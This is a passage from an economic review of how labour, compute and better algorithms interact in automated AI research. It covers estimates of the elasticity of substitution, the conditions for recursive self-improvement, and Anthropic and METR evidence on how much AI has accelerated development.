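*Estimates by Whitfill and Wu, with standard errors in brackets.*

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of fixed proportions. When Whitfill and Wu also allowed for errors in the underlying data, the standard errors in the top row rose to 0.66 and 0.42, but the two results are still far apart.

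The same purchases can lead to opposite conclusions. In an invented example, wages stay constant over some period, the price of compute halves, staff numbers double, and research compute and training compute both grow 12-fold.

| | Total research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | halves | rises 6-fold |
| Quantity per employee | rises 6-fold | halves |
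| Spending relative to wages paid | rises 3-fold | rises 3-fold |
| Implied σ | 2.6 | 0.4 |

An experiment becomes more expensive because its size grows 12-fold while the price of computation only halves. The company's spending is the same in both columns. If compute has become cheaper and its share of spending has risen, the company must be replacing labour with compute, so σ is above one. If experiments have become more expensive and their share has risen, the company must be unable to replace them easily with labour, so σ is below one.

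A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave much the same explanation in an early discussion of the work, and the authors agreed. The commenter added that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018, which weakens the case that companies were buying more compute to relieve a shortage of experiments.

Another problem with the near-frontier estimate is that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, because research compute is always a third of training compute in these data. The regression's outcome therefore varies only with staff numbers. An estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had slightly more staff when staff were relatively expensive. That could indicate strong complementarity, but a hiring boom that raised both wages and staff numbers would produce the same result.

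In the forum version, Whitfill and Wu wrote that, if they had to choose, they would pick the near-frontier estimate. They reasoned that if total compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ. They called this argument far from airtight, and it is weaker still when training compute is already part of the quantity being explained. The later paper does not choose between the estimates.

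### Research compute, wages and other weak points

Whitfill and Wu's assumption that experiments always use one third as much compute as training is the weakest part of the data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as training, which is 27 times the assumed ratio. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since a company's "training" budget can include runs that never lead to a product.

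Another commenter reached a similar conclusion from prices. Whitfill and Wu's assumptions imply that OpenAI's research in 2023 and 2024 used about $30 million of compute, but the company had spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that understating research compute by the same factor every year would shift only the constant and leave σ unchanged. They accepted that the discrepancy should make people less confident in the estimates.

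Their reply is correct if the error is constant, but the ratio may have changed over time. In the invented example, if research compute had fallen from a third of training compute to a sixth, the two values of σ would be 1.6 and 0.8 instead of 2.6 and 0.4. If the ratio had more than doubled, each employee would have had more experiments even though every experiment cost six times as much, and no positive σ could account for that. Cunningham and colleagues mention that estimates for Chinese companies and the OLMo 3 family of models are similar to the 90% figure. These estimates suggest that the split is similar across developers today, but not that it was the same in 2016.

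The wage data are less of a worry, because DeepMind has the best data and its results are close to those for all four companies. But Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is a constant 40% of total pay, and a commenter pointed out that equity at AI companies is now worth hundreds of times what it was in 2017. If total pay rose faster than their data show, their estimate of 2.58 is too high.

Companies may also not be using the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. The same commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by 50% and doubling its chips by 18%, yet the company appeared to spend far more on chips. By this reckoning, the ratio of chip spending to researcher spending was nine times what the output gains justified. The authors replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would cut the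 gap to a factor of about 3.6. They agreed that estimates of σ could be biased if companies struggle to absorb new staff quickly or get discounts on large chip orders.

Simultaneity is harder to deal with. If AI research becomes more productive for reasons unrelated to prices, companies may bid up wages and buy more compute per employee at the same time, which would look like a response to prices in the regression. Whitfill and Wu tried to remove this bias by using only the part of wages that follows local pay for skilled workers. Their estimates of σ were then 2.77 for total compute and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments. However, local pay is a much weaker predictor of the relative price in the near-frontier version, and the AI boom may have raised local pay in San Francisco.

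Prices, staff and compute also followed strong trends over the decade. Companies learned in that time that larger models work better, which would have led them to buy more compute at any given price. The model holds the weight on compute, γ, constant, so it attributes the whole shift toward compute to lower prices and probably overstates σ for total compute. With only four companies, it is hard to separate one trend from another, and the standard errors are probably too small.

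### What changes if better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The most consequential objection on the forum concerned the conditions for explosive growth. A commenter argued that better algorithms increase effective experiment compute as much as they increase AI labour. If so, growth is explosive whenever φ + λ is above one, whatever the value of σ.

The authors called this an update to their views. They worked out a version in which the efficiency of experiments and the efficiency of AI labour improve separately. If σ is below one in that version, φ + λ has to be above one for both kinds of efficiency, unless φ for AI labour is above one by itself.

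They also noticed that compute had become cheaper faster than they had assumed, which changed their estimate of σ. With algorithmic efficiency doubling every eight months, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They report the same figure in the paper's appendix, in the row for an adjusted price of compute, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. But the estimate has moved from above one to below it, although the standard error of 0.10 means σ could easily be one.

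The equation in their forum reply appears to leave out a term, because it adjusts the price of compute for better algorithms but not the quantity. If each chip does twice as much, effective compute costs half as much, and each employee also has twice as much of it. The original estimate is above one because compute per employee rose faster than its relative price fell. Adding the same algorithmic gains to both rates keeps σ above one, at roughly 1.5 if the data followed steady trends. So the result that labour and total compute are substitutes probably still holds despite this objection, though in a weaker form.

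The near-frontier estimate stays the same, because more efficient algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments. A company could avoid this limit by keeping the capability of its largest models fixed for a while, so that each experiment needed less and less compute.

### Earlier evidence from computer vision

Whitfill and Wu describe their estimate as the first for frontier AI companies, but Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson had already tested σ on published research in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). They collected 151 image-classification and object-detection models from 2012 to 2021, measured how far each improved on the standard model of its time, and related the gain to training compute and the quality of the research team. To measure team quality, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal rankings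 from their authors' records.

In the combined data, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. In the research equation, this makes λ about 0.42 to 0.47. Across all the models, the results imply that a company minimizing its costs would spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on compute. In American academic science and engineering, equipment typically accounts for 3% to 20% of the research budget.

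These figures assume that σ is one. To test this, Besiroglu and colleagues added a term that measures how unbalanced each team's mix of compute and human capital was. If the two were complements, unbalanced teams would make less progress than the formula predicts. The estimates of σ clustered tightly around one and were slightly above it where there was the most data.

This test has an advantage over the one based on company budgets, because it compares many teams working in the same year and does not rely on prices. But it uses an approximation of the CES function that becomes less accurate as σ moves away from 1. The value of σ also depends on the scale used to measure human capital, which has no natural unit. Most importantly, compute here includes only the training of the published model, not the experiments that led to it, so the study is only indirect evidence on whether a shortage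 of experiments would hold back automated researchers.

### An experiment that would identify σ

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive and cited no other estimate of this parameter. They suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes randomized compute budgets. Random assignment would remove the simultaneity problem, because a team's compute would not depend on a boom or a manager's opinion of its project.

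The changes in labour would have to be large. The table shows how much research effort rises when a team's labour grows and its compute stays fixed, if labour and compute start with equal shares.

| σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.33-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 2/3 | 1.37-fold | 2.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 0.95 | 1.41-fold | 3.1-fold | 8.7-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
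| 2.58 | 1.47-fold | 4.6-fold | 35-fold |

*Research effort compared with a team that has the original amount of labour.*

Doubling the labour produces almost the same gain at σ = 2/3 as at σ = 1, and ordinary differences between projects would hide the gap. With 100 times the labour, the gains differ by a factor of three. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of people because it is cheaper. It would also make the experiment far more informative, because a company can run 100 times as many AI agents on a project but can't assign 100 times as many people.

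Their cheapest proposal is a survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. In principle the answers are enough to calculate λ, the two shares and σ. But the managers' guesses would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to show whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes, so questions about 10 or 100 times the labour would work better.

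The experiment should also vary the size of the model on which a team's improvements must work, because even a precise σ for total compute would not show whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. The number of near-frontier experiments is the right measure if teams with a 10-fold larger target model need 10 times the compute to make the same progress, and total compute is the right measure if they need little more. Progress could usefully be measured as the reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, checked at the target size.

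The teams would need several months, because people and AI agents who suddenly have 100 times the labour must first learn to use it. A shorter trial would make σ look too low. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries from each other during the trial, or teams with little compute would benefit from experiments run by the others. Doing this would put a company at a disadvantage in a race with its competitors.

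## Feedback loops with several possible bottlenecks

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues consider five inputs that could hold back AI research once AI systems do much of the work: human labour, experiment compute, inference compute, data and training compute. They ask when better AI would keep speeding up AI progress even if the other inputs didn't grow. They roughly estimate that the feedback is a little over half as strong as this would require, and that it is getting stronger.

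### When a loop sustains itself

The model relies on a different elasticity from σ, the elasticity of an output with respect to an input. This is the percentage by which the output rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Both exponents in the research equation, dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ, are elasticities of this kind.

Better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They make new discoveries easier or harder to find, and φ measures that direct effect. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems contribute more to research. If 1% better algorithms raise capability by u%, and 1% more capability raises algorithmic progress by w%, the combined effect of this second route is u·w. Progress in algorithms then shows a self-sustaining acceleration if

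φ + u·w > 1.

The threshold is one because the growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A. When A rises by 1%, its growth rate increases only if dA/dt rises by more than 1%. Davidson and Houlden's median values correspond to φ = 0.75 and u·w = 0.3, which add up to 1.05, just above the threshold. If u·w were 0.2, AI would still contribute to research, but growth would slow unless the company added people or chips.

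The condition leaves out how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, such as the time needed to train a model and put it to work on research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot approach infinity by a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. Even if it does not, growth could still be faster than exponential.

### How a shortage weakens the loop

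A loop that passes the test today may fail it later, because elasticities can change. In Davidson and Houlden's case, u·w is λ times AI labour's share of research effort, and acceleration requires a share above 42%. Suppose the share starts at 50% and experiment compute is fixed. If σ between AI labour and compute is 2/3, the share drops below 42% once AI labour has doubled. If σ is 0.95, AI labour has to grow about 600-fold before the share drops that far.

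Three of the five inputs could weaken the link from capability to research. Human labour is the scarce input if AI can do only some parts of the work. The part it can't do might be taste, a researcher's sense of which questions matter and which results to trust. *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this in which Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked various versions of Claude, its own model, what to do next. Another copy of Claude judged the answers, and rated the best April 2026 version's choice better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best November 2025 version. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

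Experiment compute could also hold back automated researchers, though Whitfill and Wu's estimates leave it unclear how much. Inference compute limits how many automated researchers a company can run, but adding more helps only while they can still find improvements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but gained almost nothing after the first few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, but on that task they seem to have run out of ideas before they ran out of inference compute.

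Data and training compute affect the link from algorithms to capability. Researchers disagree about whether data will run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. They think filtering out poor text helps only once, but AI could help build new practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

They offer a deliberately extreme example for training compute. Let capability be min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system 10 times as capable, but further improvements in algorithms do nothing until the company gets more chips. The example exaggerates Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some innovations help more in larger runs. But researchers may have found such innovations because they expected ever larger runs. A company with a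 fixed stock of chips would have good reason to seek algorithms that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do.

More capable AI brings in more revenue, which can relieve some of these shortages by paying for chips and data. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although outside investment still funds most of their spending. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but leave it out of their estimate because they expect it to work more slowly.

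### A spurt of progress that stalls

AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. To see what follows, suppose training has two necessary steps whose compute costs add up. Overall efficiency is then given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Apart from the choice of units, this is the CES function with σ = 1/2. Let A₁ be the efficiency of initial training on text and A₂ the efficiency of reinforcement learning, and suppose AI can improve only A₂. At the start, a model needs 100 units of compute, 90 of them for reinforcement learning. A₂ then improves 2-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the second, 8-fold in the third and so on.

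| Year | Initial training | Reinforcement learning | Total compute | Improvement in overall efficiency that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 1.8-fold |
| 2 | 10 | 11.3 | 21.3 | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 10 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 1.9-fold |
| 4 | 10 | 0.09 | 10.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 5 | 10 | 0.003 | 10.0 | 1.01-fold |

*Compute needed to train a model of given capability when AI improves only one of two steps.*

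After two years, progress is clearly accelerating, but two years later it has almost stopped, even though reinforcement learning is improving faster than ever. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ equals reinforcement learning's share of total compute, which falls from 90% to under 1%. If people meanwhile improved initial training 1.5-fold a year, overall progress would settle at that rate, which is the growth ceiling.

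The table even overstates how much the fast step improves, because that improvement is supposed to come from more capable AI, and capability would hardly be rising by the fourth year.

A spurt can also end when an algorithm nears its natural limit. Code that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, as with code that runs models faster, and less in the design of new architectures. Anthropic's results fit the first part of that prediction. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how wasteful the original code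 was, so a real training run shouldn't be expected to speed up as much.

A stall need not be permanent. Once initial training accounts for nearly all the compute, a 1% improvement there matters far more than before, so developers would move people and AI to work on it. If AI learned to improve that step too, a second spurt of progress would follow.

### Why narrow capabilities may accelerate alone

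The loop depends on how good AI is at improving algorithms, not on whether it can run a hospital or negotiate a contract. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into algorithmic research, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy, and include only the narrow ones in the loop condition.

When algorithms accelerate, broad capabilities do too if each 1% improvement in algorithms keeps raising them by the same percentage. They may not if that percentage, the elasticity, falls as algorithms improve. For example, suppose the sum in the loop condition is 1.1, so algorithms accelerate, but each 1% improvement in algorithms lowers the elasticity by 0.2%. The corresponding sum for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so their growth slows while algorithms keep accelerating.

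Data could cause the split, because many tasks outside algorithmic research need scarce feedback from experts. If expert feedback and algorithms are complements, each further improvement in algorithms raises broad capability by a smaller amount.

Mathematics, software and computational chemistry might then advance very quickly while messier work improves at an ordinary pace. Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division between the two kinds of work a strong simplification. For example, a system that is very good at optimizing benchmarks might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost all kinds of work.

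### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

To put numbers on the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They split w into λ and the effect of capability on research effort, R, and rearrange the condition. With gains in A and R measured in log points, it becomes

λ/(1 − φ) × gain in R per index point × index points per gain in A > 1.

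They set λ/(1 − φ) to one because they assume algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They set the last factor to 6.5 based on the relationship between training compute and the index, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Each index point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. In other words, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index, and those seven points must triple research effort.

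Claude Opus 4.8 is only one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a 4-fold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point compounded over 16 points. With a 9% gain, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.56.

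If the elasticities stayed constant, a loop of that strength would still multiply the algorithmic progress from added staff and experiment compute by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, in the long run. So a doubling of the pace would not by itself show that the acceleration had become self-sustaining.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result.

| Assumption changed | Gain needed per index point | Estimated gain per index point |
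|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Labour is one third of research effort, with σ = 1 | 15% | 3% |

*Effect of changing one assumption at a time.*

The 2.5-fold figure is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for initial training at the largest scales, and the 10-fold figure is Epoch AI's February 2026 estimate for all software improvements together. With the 10-fold figure, the loop is already strong enough. The last two rows are evidence against this. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Even if Anthropic's staff get four times as much done, research effort rises by less than that, because it also depends on compute. The estimate also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different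 model, Opus 4.8.

Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's researchers reported a 2-fold median gain from Claude Opus 4.6 in February and a 4-fold average gain from Mythos Preview soon afterwards. He doubts the absolute figures because software engineers in an earlier study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. It is easier to believe that the gain is rising. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill describe their calibration as very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

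### How fast the candidate inputs are growing

If the inputs are complements, the slowest-growing one sets the growth ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the growth rates below. Epoch AI measured the growth of staff and chips, Robi Rahman and David Owen measured training compute, and OpenAI described its use of AI for coding when it launched GPT-5.6. The figure for training text comes from the dataset sizes in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

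| Input | Latest measured growth | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | 2- to 3-fold a year (all staff at leading companies, 2023–2025) | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Experiment compute | no direct measurement; all AI chips, 3.3-fold a year | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Inference compute for research | no yearly figure; coding's share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, July 2026 |
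| Training compute | 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010 | Rahman and Owen, 2024 |
| Data | no current measurement; training text, 2.7-fold a year, 2020–2024 | *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026 |

*Growth of the five candidate bottlenecks.*

Among the measured inputs, staff and text have grown slightly more slowly than the rest. Staff and chips, the two main inputs to research before coding agents, have grown at nearly the same rate, so neither became very scarce relative to the other. A bottleneck between them would therefore have been hard to notice.

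These rates are poor guides to the next few years. A company with 3,000 employees that kept growing 2.5-fold a year would have almost 300,000 after five years. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for coding inference cannot continue for long either, because a share can't exceed 100%. That limit also means the share was at most 1% at the start. Chips that are running coding agents can't be used for experiments, so giving more chips to coding may ease one possible bottleneck while making another worse.

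Data is the largest gap in the table. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on it, and the number of tokens is a poor measure of the supply of expert feedback or good tasks for models to practice on.

### Anthropic's code and Anthropic's pace

Anthropic has published more than other companies about how AI contributes to its research. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Yet in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no evidence in the company's data that AI had lastingly doubled the company's pace of development.

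Complementary tasks would produce this gap. If writing code used to take half of all working time and became 8 times as fast, the whole job would be only 1.8 times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and its formula is the same as the one for two algorithms whose compute requirements add, with time in place of compute. Anthropic cites the law and reports one symptom of it, which is that engineers now struggle to review all the code Claude writes. Staff also come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

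But the gap could have other causes. Some of the new code does work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Such work can be useful without speeding up development of the next model. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

A large gain in labour can have little effect on progress even if labour and compute are not complements. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain its staff had seen. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as roughly a 40-fold speed-up of labour and argues that so much labour would do far more than double progress. If Anthropic is right, the elasticity of substitution, σ, could be 1/2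 with equal shares for labour and compute, but it could also be 1 with a labour share of 19%, since either combination turns 40 times the labour into about twice the research effort.

Newer evidence puts the pace close to the twofold mark. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after 11 weeks of access to internal data. The main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

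The two findings differ less than they appear to. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, the AI-attributable pace is about 1.7, still below two. METR also included newer, unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while figures in the private version implied 1.97 on one indicator.

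METR's number is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so the acceleration could be limited to those tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A faster trend could also have causes other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

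Taken at face value, a 1.9-fold pace is some evidence against very strong complementarity. If half of earlier progress came from software, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the half from compute continued at the same rate, software must have improved 2.8 times as fast as before. That is more than σ = 1/2 with equal shares allows, because even unlimited labour could then only double research effort. The 1.4-fold figure requires software to have improved only 1.8 times as fast, which is within that limit. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

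Later gains in staff productivity could be more informative. In October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. But if the output of labour did rise from 6 to 12 times its original level, research effort would rise by 41% at σ = 1 and by only 8% at σ = 1/2, again with equal shares.

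## Human-only tasks and inference efficiency in automated AI research

A company with a fixed stock of chips can get more research out of its AI systems if they learn tasks that only people could do before, or if they do more work per chip on tasks they already perform. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls the first kind of progress capability and the second efficiency, and shows that a software intelligence explosion requires both. He estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. Research tasks are complements in his model, but the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) hardly affects whether an explosion occurs.

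### Capability and efficiency

Most models of the explosion treat research effort, R, as a single quantity to which researchers add different amounts. Tadepalli objects that these models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. They also imply that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. To avoid these implications, he applies the task model of Aghion and colleagues to AI research.

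His company divides a fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed amount of inference compute among the tasks to produce as much research as possible. As in that model, AI can replace people completely within automated tasks and not at all in the others.

In Tadepalli's model, a 1% rise in the quality of algorithms, A, helps in two ways. It raises AI labour, X, by η%, where X is the number of human researchers whose work the chips could match on automated tasks. It also shrinks the human-only share, the part of research that AI cannot do, by μ%, so this share keeps falling but never reaches zero. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* instead starts from AI that can already do all AI research. Tadepalli's approach has a practical advantage because researchers can try to measure the speed of automation today.

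### Two limits on research effort

Suppose AI labour is unlimited and the human-only share is n. If the L researchers spread out evenly over the remaining tasks, each task gets L/n. Because ρ is negative, the terms for the automated tasks shrink to zero, which leaves

R = [n·(L/n)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = L·n^(1/ρ − 1).

In terms of σ, the exponent is −1/(1 − σ), so research effort has the same limit as output in Aghion and colleagues' model:

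L·(1 − automated share)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Research effort also can't exceed L + X, the total supply of human and AI labour. It reaches that total only when every task gets the same amount of labour, because an uneven split wastes some labour when tasks are complements.

| AI labour relative to human labour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
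| 10 times | 4.3-fold | 11-fold | 11-fold |
| 100 times | 5.5-fold | 68-fold | 101-fold |
| 1,000 times | 5.8-fold | 207-fold | 958-fold |
| Unlimited | 5.9-fold | 366-fold | about 134,000-fold |

*Research effort compared with human researchers alone, at σ = 0.61.*

If only efficiency improves, the company moves down a column of the table. With half of the tasks automated, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times human labour raises the gain in research effort only from 4.3-fold to 5.8-fold, because the other half of the tasks still depends on the same people.

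If only capability improves, the company moves along a row of the table, automating more tasks with the same amount of AI labour. With 10 times as much AI labour as human labour, automating 90% of tasks instead of 50% raises research effort from 4.3-fold to 11-fold. Automating more than that adds almost nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Once the automated share of tasks passes AI's share of total labour, X/(L + X), which is 91% in this case, people go back to helping with automated tasks because each would otherwise get too little AI labour. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. Without them, the number of automated researchers stays the same, however many tasks each can do.

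### The condition for an explosion

As algorithms improve, AI labour grows in proportion to A^η and the human-only limit in proportion to A^(μ/(1 − σ)). Research effort eventually grows at the slower of these two rates. If m is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ), the research equation becomes, in the long run,

dA/dt = constant × A^(φ + λ·m),

and progress accelerates if φ + λ·m is above one. Cunningham and colleagues' loop condition has the same form, with u·w in place of λ·m. Tadepalli splits the condition into two ratios, and both must exceed one:

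efficiency returns = λ·η/(1 − φ)

capability returns = λ·μ/[(1 − σ)·(1 − φ)].

Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the human-only limit doubles for the same increase in effort. The smaller of the two determines how progress behaves in the long run.

When σ is below one, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is φ > 1, which is much harder to meet. This is because the fixed input in their model is research compute, and research always needs as much of it as before. In the present model, the scarce input is human labour, and every improvement in AI reduces the part of research that needs it. An explosion is therefore possible even though people never become entirely unnecessary.

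The explosion can be slow even when the condition is met. Suppose AI labour already accounts for nearly all research effort, λ is one, and efficiency initially grows at 0.92 log points a year, Tadepalli's estimate of the recent pace. With returns of 1.07, efficiency would be growing about 1.4 times as fast after five years as at the start, and would become infinite after about 17 years. With returns of 2.2, near the top of his range, it would become infinite after two years. A forecast of whether progress will soon become dramatic therefore depends on how far the smaller return is above one.

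### From time horizons to the automated share

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the speed of automation from the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined this as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes half the time.

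He converts horizons into an automated share by assuming that a model can do every task up to its horizon and none longer. The automated share is then the fraction of all research hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

He also needs to know how research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. He assumes that above four hours they follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of length reduces the hours in still longer tasks by the same factor. This gives

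human-only share = constant × horizon^(−k).

Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−1.31), or 0.40, so AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. If people were still needed for half of all research, one doubling would reduce that share to 20% and a second to 8%.

The estimate of k uses 96 tasks that METR paid skilled people to complete, but only 15 of the tasks took more than four hours. With a threshold of one hour instead of four, k falls to 0.52, and each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. Data from experienced open-source developers working on real programming issues give a k of 1.87, which means each doubling automates 73%. Those developers were asked to choose issues that would take at most two hours, which removes most of the long tasks and probably makes k too high.

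### Calculating the two returns

Tadepalli doesn't need separate values for λ, φ, η and μ. If past growth was steady, efficiency (A) grew λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as research effort (R), so efficiency returns are the ratio of those two growth rates. Capability returns are the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, divided by the product of (1 − σ) and the growth rate of research effort.

He measures the growth of research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown by about 0.86 log points (2.4-fold) a year. He combines four estimates for efficiency.

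| What the estimate measures | Growth in log points a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training compute needed for a fixed language-model performance | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training compute needed for a fixed image-recognition score | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Training innovations that help equally at every scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |
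| Weighted average | 0.92 | |

*Estimates behind Tadepalli's value for efficiency growth.*

Efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

Only the first row measures inference efficiency, which determines how much AI labour the chips supply. Used alone, that estimate would give returns of 1.36. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues inferred it from the prices of a small number of open models over about a year and a half, and their 90% interval runs from a 1.5-fold to a 6.8-fold improvement a year. Part of the gain may also have come from training smaller models for longer, which a company with fixed compute could not keep doing. The last row pulls the average down sharply, and leaving it out would raise the returns to 1.26. Whether efficiency passes the threshold therefore depends partly on how much weight each estimate gets.

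Estimates of efficiency returns also depend on which research input is used. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. If progress at the leading companies depends on ideas from the whole sector, returns could be about 4.4.

For capability, he starts from METR's finding that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would not allow. He attributes 46% of it to better algorithms. With σ = 0.61, the value from GATE, capability returns are

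(1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93)/[(1 − 0.61) × 0.86] = 3.45.

Each doubling of cumulative research effort thus divides the human-only share by about 2.5 and multiplies the human-only limit by about 11. Research effort itself would increase by less, because it also depends on AI labour.

At σ = 0, the factor 1 − σ equals one, and capability returns fall to 1.16/0.86 = 1.35. Under fixed proportions, halving the human-only share only doubles the limit, because each researcher then has half as many tasks to cover. The share is still shrinking fast enough for that to suffice, though this conclusion depends on k.

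| k | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.37 | 3.1 |
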